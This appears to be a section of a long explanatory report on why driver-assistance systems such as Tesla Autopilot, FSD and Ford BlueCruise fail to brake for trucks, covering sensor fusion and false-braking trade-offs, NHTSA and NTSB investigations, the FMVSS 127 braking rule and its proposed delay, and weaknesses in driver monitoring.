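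In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many of these additional crashes there were or whether any of the vehicles ahead were trucks, so the crashes show a failure of camera detection but not a particular weakness with heavy vehicles.

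Tesla began to update the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla told the agency that, by its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed beforehand. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said during an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The phrase suggests that the network uses the light levels each pixel records before the usual processing into a picture. This could preserve small differences in brightness, such as those between a white trailer and a pale sky. It could not recover detail lost because pixels had reached their maximum or because fog had scattered the light before it reached the lens.

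NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for evidence on these points in 24 requests. Among other things, it seeks the greatest distances at which the cameras can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would be valuable because a driver travelling at 69 mph needs about 114 metres to react and stop. If a system could detect a truck in fog only from 80 metres away, it should slow down or alert the driver before the truck comes into range.

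The letter also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A silent yellow alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen is less likely to notice it. The letter further asks about changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents. In the same letter, NHTSA asked whether public statements were accurate, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

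Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension on 6 August that gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the request about false braking. The answers do not appear to be public. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep much of the material confidential, as it did in the first stage. At that stage, nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were either fully redacted or requests for redaction, according to Land Line. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as active in October 2026.

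In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a limited group of drivers. The release notes, as reproduced by Teslarati, claim a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and attribute it to an improved vision network trained on millions of internet videos. They also claim better speed control in bad weather, but do not state how far away the system can detect heavy vehicles, either in fog or in clear air.

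## How a detection becomes braking, and when it does not

After a camera or radar detects something ahead, software must predict whether the car will hit it and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify braking. Developers set the threshold for that evidence. The car may drive into a truck without slowing if the threshold is too high, and will sometimes brake hard for a bridge when traffic is close behind the car if it is too low.

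### Matching, predicting and braking

Designs differ, but emergency braking that uses both a camera and a radar typically works in four steps:

1. **Matching:** Software compares the position and speed of each radar echo with those of each object in the picture. If they agree closely enough, it treats them as one object.
2. **Prediction:** It projects the paths of the car and the object over the next few seconds and checks whether they meet.
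3. **Time to collision:** It divides the distance to the object by the closing speed. A truck 68 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30.8 metres a second is 2.2 seconds away.
4. **Threshold:** It acts if that time is short enough and its confidence in the object is high enough.

The car may then warn the driver or apply the brakes by itself. It may also add force if the driver brakes too gently, a function that NHTSA's 2017 report on the Williston crash calls dynamic brake support.

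Software can fail to match camera and radar readings even when both sensors have detected the truck. If the camera's distance estimate is 10% too long, a trailer 100 metres away appears to be at 110 metres, ten metres beyond the radar echo. Software that tolerates a difference of five metres will treat the two readings as separate objects, each detected by only one sensor.

A collision with a truck standing in the lane is easy to predict because the truck is already in the way, but a collision with a crossing truck is much harder to predict. At a steady 11 mph, the front of the Delray Beach truck would have crossed the car's line of travel about 2.6 seconds before impact. The car needed 68 metres to stop under hard braking, and without braking it covered that distance in 2.2 seconds. A system that waited until the truck was directly ahead would have had about four-tenths of a second to detect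 it, match the readings and start braking in time to stop.

To brake earlier, the system would have had to predict that the truck would not stop. A truck moving at 11 mph can stop in about four metres under ordinary braking of 3 metres per second squared. Until its bumper is within four metres of the car's path, it moves like a truck whose driver is about to wait at the line. It covers those four metres in 0.8 seconds, so even good prediction would have raised the time available to only about 1.2 seconds. A system that braked any sooner would also brake for many drivers who roll up to a junction and stop normally.

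### Tesla's account of Delray Beach

Tesla's emergency braking required the camera and radar data to agree, and in the Delray Beach crash they never did. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera system "did not consistently detect and track the truck".

The word "consistently" suggests that the camera detected the truck some of the time. Gaps in detection can delay braking considerably. If the chance of detection in each picture is p, and the software needs n successive detections, the average wait in pictures is:

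wait = (1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ × (1 − p))

Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software needs five detections in a row. If it detects the truck in 90% of pictures, the average wait is about seven pictures, or a quarter of a second. At 50%, the average wait is 62 pictures, or 2.1 seconds, and a car at 69 mph travels 64 metres in that time. In this illustrative calculation, the chance of detection in each picture doesn't depend on the others. In practice, pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses a blank trailer in one is likely to miss it in the next.

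Even a match that confirmed the detection might not have led to braking. Tesla also said that it had not designed its collision warning and emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. The NTSB attributed the lack of a warning or braking to the system's "design limitations", a term that covers both explanations.

### What agreement costs and what it buys

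Suppose a camera detects a truck with probability 0.9 and a radar independently detects it with probability 0.5. A system that requires both detections will detect the truck with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A system that accepts either will detect it with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. On these figures alone, requiring both looks like a poor choice.

Systems do not brake for every detection because real hazards are rare. Suppose a car meets one real obstruction per million kilometres and passes under a bridge or sign every two kilometres. It passes 500,000 overhead structures for each real obstruction. If the camera system mistakes only one structure in 10,000 for an obstruction, the car will brake falsely 50 times for each real one.

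Now suppose the radar is much worse and mistakes one structure in 100. The table shows the results of each rule over 100 million kilometres, in which a fleet of cars would meet 100 real obstructions.

| Rule for braking | Real obstructions detected | False brakings | Share of brakings with a real cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Radar alone | 50 | 500,000 | 0.01% |
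| Either sensor | 95 | About 505,000 | 0.02% |
| Both sensors | 45 | 50 | 47% |

For someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year, a system that relies on the camera alone would brake falsely about every 16 months. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce that to about once in 130 years, but the system would miss 55 obstructions instead of ten.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm false braking does. Relying on the camera alone would detect 45 more obstructions but cause 4,950 more false brakings, or 110 for each additional detection. Most false brakings are brief and harmless, whereas running under a trailer at 69 mph is often fatal, so the camera alone could be better on a purely statistical comparison. But a manufacturer also has to consider that drivers annoyed by false braking may switch the system off, and that the system itself causes any collision that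 results from false braking.

Developers can also require agreement between sensors for full braking but let one sensor trigger a warning, or accept a single sensor's detection when its confidence is very high. The system can also brake gently at first and harder as the evidence accumulates, although a crossing truck leaves little time for this.

### When the sensors are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. The assumption makes little difference to missed trucks in this example. If the camera detects 90% of trucks and the radar detects 50%, the share detected by both is between 40% and 50%, however their errors are related.

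The number of false brakings depends heavily on whether the same bridges mislead both the camera and the radar. If every bridge that misleads the camera also misleads the radar, requiring both to detect an obstacle leaves all 5,000 false brakings in place. The system would then miss half the trucks without reducing false braking. A bridge beyond a dip in the road could mislead both sensors.

Average detection rates can also hide a type of truck that both sensors often miss. A camera that detects 90% of all trucks might detect only 30% of crossing trailers, because they were rare in its training data, and the radar might detect only 20% of them, because they produce little Doppler shift. A system that required both detections would then detect only about 6% of crossing trailers, even if the sensors were independent for that type of truck. The overall figure of 0.45 would greatly overstate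 the chance of detection in the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach.

False alarms can also cluster. A commuter whose car misreads a particular bridge may experience false braking there every day, while most other drivers never experience it.

### Complaints of false braking

NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner heavy trucks since May 2023. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026), the agency had 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road, and the case was still active in November 2026. In some incidents the truck came to a complete stop in its lane, creating a hazard that a car behind may fail to detect.

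The eighteen complaints show that the problem occurs in actual driving, not only in calculations like the one above. They cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs, because not every driver complains and the number of kilometres driven is unknown. Truck drivers who commented on a proposed braking rule for heavy trucks also described false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend.

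### Why early systems ignored crossing traffic

Carmakers and regulators developed emergency braking to prevent rear-end crashes. In 2007, NHTSA sponsored a project by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, to devise tests for it. The project's final report, in 2011, found that radar, cameras and combinations of the two worked for rear-end collisions. The project also tested systems with a vehicle driving straight across the car's path and one turning left across it, but no system responded reliably in any configuration or setting.

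NHTSA quotes the project's explanation that a crossing target is "usually recognized very late or not at all prior to impact". The project also said it was hard to predict what vehicles would do before such crashes, and to respond without causing more false braking. It concluded that carmakers were unlikely to offer emergency braking for crossing vehicles in the near future and that other technologies might suit these crashes better.

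Rear-end crashes were a sensible first target for emergency braking because they are common and the vehicle ahead is usually in plain view in the same lane. In March 2016, two months before the Williston crash, 20 manufacturers representing 99% of the US market agreed to make emergency braking standard on nearly all cars by September 2022. IIHS expected the agreement to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, an estimate based on rear-end crashes alone.

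Shortly after the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track, driving them towards a target vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking ahead in the same lane. It ran each test under manual driving, with adaptive cruise control, and with cruise control and lane centring together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the tests. Adaptive cruise control generally braked hard enough that emergency braking was not needed.

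NHTSA then tested the cars with a realistic artificial vehicle crossing straight ahead or turning left across their path. Neither car responded effectively. NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect. Its report gives no speeds or success rates for these runs, and two cars are a small sample. But NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers, and none said it had designed emergency braking for crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016. BMW warned in its manual for the 2016 7-Series that the car's adaptive cruise control would not slow down for cross traffic.

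The report also shows that both sensors in the Williston car were poorly suited to detecting a crossing trailer. The camera used a Mobileye EyeQ3 chip, whose software classified vehicles from a large set of images of their rears, so the side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car. The system braked only when both sensors agreed.

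### How newer systems respond to trucks

The best evidence on trucks from ordinary driving is IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), which compared police-reported crash rates for 2016 to 2020 models with and without collision warning and emergency braking. It used more than 160,000 crashes in 18 US states. Cars with the technology had 53% fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles, but 38% fewer with medium or heavy trucks.

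With the technology, cars still have 47 of every 100 crashes they would otherwise have with passenger vehicles, and 62 of every 100 with trucks. IIHS estimated that closing this gap would prevent another 5,500 crashes with trucks a year. The study covers only cars that hit a vehicle from behind, so it does not show whether the technology prevents any crossing-path collisions.

IIHS and Transport Canada also tested five 2021 and 2022 models, from Acura, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, at 31 to 44 mph. The cars warned the driver in about nine out of ten approaches to a standard imitation car, but in fewer than eight out of ten approaches to a school bus, a fire truck, a tractor-trailer and a trailer without its tractor. David Kidd, one of the researchers, said that large vehicles should be easier to detect but that their dimensions seemed to confuse the software.

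All five models had the highest rating in IIHS's original braking test, which used only an imitation car and speeds of 12 and 25 mph. According to IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), these conditions represented less than 3% of the rear-end crashes that the technology might prevent. IIHS replaced the test with one at 31, 37 and 43 mph that also includes an imitation motorcycle and a real trailer.

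The test trailer is a 53-foot Vanguard, the same make and length as the one at Delray Beach. But it is stationary, and no other vehicle hides it. The car approaches from behind, in the centre of the lane, on a dry road in daylight. Any overhead sign or bridge must be more than five metres above the ground. The test therefore does not reproduce a truck crossing the car's path, or a fire truck that suddenly comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lanes.

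The trailer test also measures only the warning. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* explains that the test driver steers around the trailer to avoid a crash, so the test does not show whether the car would have braked in time. To earn points, the car must warn the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact.

A warning that late may not give the driver time to stop. At 43 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start reacting 2.9 seconds before the projected impact to avoid it. If warned at 2.1 seconds, that driver would hit the trailer at about 33 mph. A driver who was already watching the road might react sooner, and automatic braking might help, but the trailer test measures neither effect.

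IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 models earned a good or acceptable rating, compared with three of the first ten small SUVs in April 2024. Every system rated good warned in time in all the trailer trials. Even the models rated poor warned in time in most trials with the trailer and the imitation car, and struggled mainly with the motorcycle.

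A good rating is only weak evidence of how a vehicle responds to trucks, because braking for the imitation car and motorcycle accounts for two-thirds of the maximum score. The trailer contributes only to the remaining third, which also covers warnings for the other two targets.

Manufacturers respond to the ratings. IIHS now requires a good or acceptable result for its highest award, which 45 models had won when Equipment World's *The Safest Pickup Trucks of 2026* (2026) appeared. The Mazda CX-5 was rated poor in its 2025 version and good after a redesign for 2026, according to FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards* (2026). Progress is less even among work vehicles. When IIHS (2026) first applied the same test to cargo vans and heavy pickups in October 2026, it rated many of them marginal or poor, although the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 earned a good rating.

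This suggests that a test with a crossing trailer could also lead to improvements. Such a test is difficult partly because a tester cannot safely drive a car at the side of a real trailer and rely on the car's brakes to stop it. A soft imitation trailer would have to resemble a real one on camera and radar and survive being hit.

### What the US braking rule requires

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It requires collision warning, emergency braking and pedestrian emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's summary, give its main requirements:

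- A car must avoid hitting a "lead vehicle" at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph, even if it cannot avoid the collision completely.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph.

The rule does not require a car to brake for crossing trucks. It defines a lead vehicle as a test vehicle ahead of the car in the same lane and facing the same direction. NHTSA's 2023 proposal had the same scope, covering an imminent crash "with a lead vehicle or pedestrian". The summary by Harris and colleagues lists no separate requirement for trucks or trailers. A car could therefore meet the standard and still not brake for the side of a trailer.

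Both Florida cars were also travelling faster than 62 mph, so even if NHTSA had extended the rule to crossing vehicles without changing its speed thresholds, the rule would have required those cars to brake but not to avoid the collision. Braking could still have helped, since each half-second of hard braking would have cut a car's speed by about 8 mph.

The standard also includes tests meant to limit false braking, according to *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026). Track tests can rule out obvious faults but cannot establish a very low error rate. If a car passes n structures without braking falsely, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-braking rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without an error. Manufacturers can collect that much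 evidence from cars on the road, but not easily on a test track.

### The timetable for the rule

After carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, the agency amended it in November 2024. The amendment clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but NHTSA refused the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the decision "disastrous" and said it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

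In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court paused the case the following month while the new administration reconsidered the standard, and the case was still paused in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to postpone the deadline for most manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that complete or modify vehicles would have until September 2032 instead of 2030. The title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts a final rule.

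NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. This is compatible with the good results at IIHS, which tests in daylight at up to 43 mph. A car at 62 mph needs about twice the distance to stop as one at 43 mph, so its sensors have to confirm an obstacle from much farther away.

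NHTSA said in its notice, as quoted by Land Line, that it was concerned manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so be unable to sell them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group found the delay particularly hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

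NHTSA is asking for comments and test data on whether the standard is practicable, how often systems brake falsely and how dangerous unexpected braking is. Data on false braking would be especially useful because measured rates could replace the assumed ones in a comparison like the one in the table above. The proposal would also clarify how closely testers must keep to the specified speeds and how they check that a system can detect its own malfunctions. NHTSA's announcement does not mention any new test with a crossing vehicle or a trailer.

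## How Level 2 designs rely on the driver

In a Level 2 car, the driver has to deal with whatever the system misses. A car that drives into the side of a truck without braking may therefore have been working as designed. Ford made a similar point about the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in which its cars hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise".

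Whether a Level 2 design is safe depends on how well drivers watch the road while the system is on. Suppose that a driver without automation misses one hazard in 100, that a Level 2 system misses one in ten, and that their misses are independent. If the driver stays equally attentive with the system on, both miss only one hazard in 1,000. If the driver relaxes and misses one in five, both miss one in 50, twice as many as the driver would miss alone. The result is worse for crossing trucks, because a system that misses nearly all of them adds almost no protection, so even a small loss of attention increases the risk.

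Research going back to 1993, which the NTSB cites in its Williston report, found that people are poor at monitoring automation and at passive watching tasks. A 2024 IIHS comparison of BMW and Nissan models, which the NTSB also cites, found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

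Advertising can further weaken the assumption that the driver is watching the road. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial at the hearing on the BlueCruise crashes in which a mother in the driver's seat pretended to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

Carmakers can make the assumption more realistic by restricting the roads on which the system runs, warning drivers who seem disengaged, and measuring attention more accurately.

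### Road limits in the manual and in the software

Tesla's manual for the Williston car had a ten-page section on driver assistance with 16 warnings and four cautions. One warning limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", which a driver could easily read as including US Highway 27A. Another passage referred more clearly to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, the manual explicitly stated that Autopilot was designed for areas without cross traffic.

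Autopilot's software did not enforce these restrictions. It required a fastened seat belt, limited the cruising speed and checked for hands on the wheel, but a driver could turn Autopilot on wherever the car detected adequate lane markings.

The NTSB found that Autopilot in the Williston car used GPS, commercial map data and speed signs read by the camera to set its maximum speed. State Road 24, which the driver took first, has no central divider, so Autopilot treated it as "non-preferred" and allowed at most 5 mph above the speed limit. It treated US 27A, where the truck crossed, as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph, even though neither road had limited access. Tesla could have used the same kind of data to prevent activation.

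Cross traffic was also to be expected on the Delray Beach road, where the NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways and 17 median crossovers in the five miles around the crash site. That is an average of one side road or driveway every 240 metres, or about every eight seconds at 69 mph.

The NTSB concluded in 2017 that drivers would continue to misuse Level 2 systems unless the software enforced the limits on their use. It argued that an operational design domain matters as much at Level 2 as at higher levels, because Level 2 systems have more limitations. IIHS had taken the same position in 2016, in comments on federal policy.

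Tesla disagreed. During the NTSB's investigation of a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the company said such limits were "not applicable" to Level 2 systems under J3016 because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver was attentive and ready to take control.

J3016 leaves enforcement to carmakers, but it applies the concept of an operational design domain to Level 2 features, and Tesla's own manual described one. The company's argument also depends on the driver being attentive, which is in doubt. Limiting the roads on which the system can operate is most useful when the driver's attention fails, because it keeps the car away from hazards that the system was never designed to detect.

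Using software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads has drawbacks. Maps can be wrong or out of date, and a system that switches off at the end of a freeway has to return control to the driver safely. The driver might also be just as inattentive without Autopilot. Still, Tesla had already decided which roads were unsuitable, so it seems reasonable to require the software to apply that decision.

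Later systems only partly enforce limits on road type. The NTSB describes two modes in the 2022 Mach-E. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped, limited-access highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, at up to 80 mph. The hands-required mode has no restriction on road type and works at up to 113 mph, so a Mach-E could steer itself along a road like US 441 if the driver held the wheel. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to the hands-required mode.

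Restricting a system to mapped roads keeps it away from crossing trucks only if the map excludes roads with junctions. General Motors (GM) limits its hands-free Super Cruise to mapped roads, but in 2022 it began adding undivided highways to the map. Map-based limits can also miss temporary hazards. Roadworks with a lower speed limit do not by themselves switch off hands-free BlueCruise, though closed or narrowed lanes usually do.

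Tesla designed FSD for city streets as well as highways, so crossing traffic is part of the system's normal environment. Limiting FSD to the roads it was designed for would not remove that traffic, which makes the older argument about road limits for Autopilot largely out of date. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars with FSD, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.

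### How long drivers could let go of the wheel

If the driver of the Williston car let go of the wheel for long enough, the car displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel". If it still detected no hands, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, and then displayed a final message. After that it slowed to a stop in its lane and switched on the hazard lights. The driver could restart the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

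Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes, sooner if there was no vehicle ahead. At lower speeds it appeared only if the car took a sufficiently sharp curve. The Williston driver went almost six minutes between alerts without the car detecting his hands, and he never let the sequence reach the second chime.

Tesla changed the timing of its warnings to touch the wheel in September 2016, with version 8 of its software. On preferred roads, the first message now came after three minutes above 45 mph if there was a vehicle ahead, and after two minutes if there was not. Between 8 and 45 mph, it came after ten minutes. Three alerts also locked the driver out of Autosteer for an hour or until the car was restarted. The lockout was probably the more important change, since it penalised drivers who waited for each warning before touching the wheel.

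By 2019, the wait depended mainly on speed. The NTSB gives 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph, with a straight-line relationship between them:

wait = 60 − (50 / 65) × (speed in mph − 25)

At 69 mph, this gives 26 seconds, close to the NTSB's figure of about 25. The table compares these limits with two others by how far a car travels at 69 mph before the first alert.

| System or rule | First hands-off alert at highway speed | Distance at 69 mph |
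|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at Williston, version 7.1 | 1 to 5 minutes | 1.9 to 9.3 km |
| Autopilot version 8, preferred roads | 2 to 3 minutes | 3.7 to 5.6 km |
| Autopilot at Delray Beach | About 25 seconds | 770 m |
| UN rule for lane-keeping systems, adopted by 2017 | 15 seconds | 460 m |
| Ford BlueCruise, hands-required mode | 15 seconds | 460 m |

The Delray Beach driver could not have received a hands-off alert before the crash. The car had detected no force on the wheel for 7.7 seconds, so the alert was not due until about 17 seconds after impact. Even the 15-second limit would have made no difference, because Autosteer had been on for only 9.9 seconds.

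Version 8's lockout might have made a difference at Williston, because the driver received seven alerts on that trip, more than twice the number that would have triggered it.

Shorter hands-off limits help keep drivers engaged over a whole journey, but they offer little protection against hitting a particular truck. Under the earlier assumptions about reaction and braking, the Delray Beach driver had to notice the danger 3.7 seconds before impact to stop in time, so a hands-off alert would have had to appear within four seconds of his letting go of the wheel. An alert that quick would also interrupt many attentive drivers whose touch was too light to register, and they might learn to ignore it.

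The last stage of the sequence, stopping the car in its lane, is also dangerous because other vehicles can hit it. In 2017, the NTSB expected more advanced systems to leave the lane before stopping. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which other vehicles hit 2020 Model 3s that had stopped on freeways with driver assistance engaged. In the Florida crash, a tractor-trailer knocked the Tesla into a second tractor-trailer. Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened, so it is unclear whether either car stopped because its driver had ignored warnings.

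### What steering force says about attention

Measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, is a cheap and simple way to detect whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, and the weight of a resting hand is enough to register. But a driver can easily keep one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and someone who is watching the road may touch it too lightly to be detected.

Some drivers have also cheated by hanging weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. In 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of one such device, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it for that use.

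The NTSB called steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for driver engagement because driving is mainly a visual task. NHTSA's later findings on crashes at emergency scenes support this, since drivers failed to react in time even though the cars had detected their hands on the wheel.

### What a camera adds and what it misses

A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly than a steering torque sensor does. The 2018 Cadillac CT6, GM's first car with Super Cruise, had one on top of the steering column. It tracked the driver's head position using infrared light, which works in the dark. Ford's Mach-E has a camera in a similar place that tracks both head position and gaze. In hands-free mode the car relies on the camera alone after activation, and in hands-required mode it also checks steering torque.

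Ford's system warns drivers who look away continuously for more than five seconds. In the Delray Beach crash, if the driver had looked away when his hands left the wheel, such a warning would have come about 2.7 seconds before impact. If he had then braked hard after a 1.5-second reaction time, he would have hit the trailer at about 46 mph instead of 69. But nobody knows where he was looking, and the camera would not have triggered a warning if he was facing the road.

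After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the system's five-second timer for warning drivers who look away. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for half a second without triggering a warning, and would spend 91% of the time looking elsewhere. At the San Antonio car's speed of 74.7 mph, the car would travel about 164 metres each time the driver looked away for 4.9 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away repeatedly, with minimal glances at the road, apparently while using the navigation system to find a charging station.

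The system also did not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in the same line of sight. The NTSB tested this with a person holding a phone upright in that position, and concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone this way without receiving a warning. A better camera system could add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and look for signs of phone use, but it would still not detect a driver who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

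Current Teslas also have a cabin camera. Since 2024, FSD has relied mainly on this camera when it has a clear view of the driver's eyes, and less on reminders to hold the wheel. According to Claims Journal, Tesla still says that Autopilot and FSD both require a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. As with roads, what Tesla tells drivers to do differs from what the car enforces.

Super Cruise allows hands-free driving but requires the driver to watch the road. A light bar on the steering wheel flashes if the camera detects the driver looking away, and further warnings follow. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. Ford has updated BlueCruise since building the two crashed cars, so their exact timings may not apply to newer models.

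Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, questioned Tesla's driver monitoring in September 2026. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had checked how the safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's face. The videos don't show how common sleeping is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, a person can sometimes defeat the monitoring long enough to sleep at the wheel.

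### The NTSB's recommendations and the replies

After Williston, the NTSB made three recommendations that correspond closely to these problems:

- **H-17-41** asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to limit their systems to the conditions for which they had designed them.
- **H-17-42** asked the same companies to sense drivers' engagement more effectively and alert them when it was lacking.
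- **H-17-38** asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers had built in the limits.

When the NTSB published its Delray Beach report in January 2020, Tesla was the only one of six manufacturers that had not officially responded to its recommendations. Tesla had given investigators a diagram of its new alert timings, but the NTSB still listed both recommendations to the company as awaiting a response. The board considered the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, but this judgment was based partly on plans and did not mean their systems met the recommendations. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk, complaining that Tesla still had not formally replied.

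NHTSA declined to develop a specific verification method and said it would instead use its existing powers if it found a trend of safety defects or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. The NTSB classified this response as unacceptable. NHTSA's approach avoids setting fixed technical requirements for a technology that is changing quickly, but it depends on enough crashes happening, and being reported, to reveal a trend. It is also poorly suited to Level 2 systems, because one that ignores a crossing truck may be performing as designed.

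After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA, in letters dated 14 April 2026, to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and give more than one kind of alert, timed to minimize how long the driver looks away. This recommendation, H-26-4, replaced two earlier ones that called for NHTSA to work first with SAE International on performance standards.

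The board asked Ford to make the same improvements in its new vehicles. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Mach-E drivers could switch off the emergency braking, one of the few safeguards that did not depend on their attention, and continue driving hands-free.

The letters do not mention the three 2017 recommendations, whose current status is unclear. The closest new equivalent on operating limits is H-26-1, which requests federal guidelines. Guidelines would be easier to issue than a binding rule, but manufacturers could ignore them.

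Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and NHTSA said it would review them, according to the journalist David Shepardson. In another report, on the hearing, Shepardson wrote that NTSB member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance. The NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, noted that carmakers disclose the difficulty of detecting stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people never read in full.

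### Tesla's 2023 recall

NHTSA's defect powers eventually led to changes in Autopilot, more than seven years after the Williston crash. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, after NHTSA's crash analysis raised concerns about weak driver monitoring and permissive use. Tesla carried out the recall by updating the cars' software over the air.

The recall update made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use outside controlled-access highways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention could temporarily lose access to Autosteer. But Tesla did not confine Autosteer to controlled-access highways, so drivers could still use it on unsuitable roads.

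In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests of the remedy had raised concerns. NHTSA noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This is a serious weakness, because the drivers who most need a safeguard against inattention may be the least willing to keep it on. The review would also consider why Tesla had released related changes outside the recall. The review's outcome is unclear.

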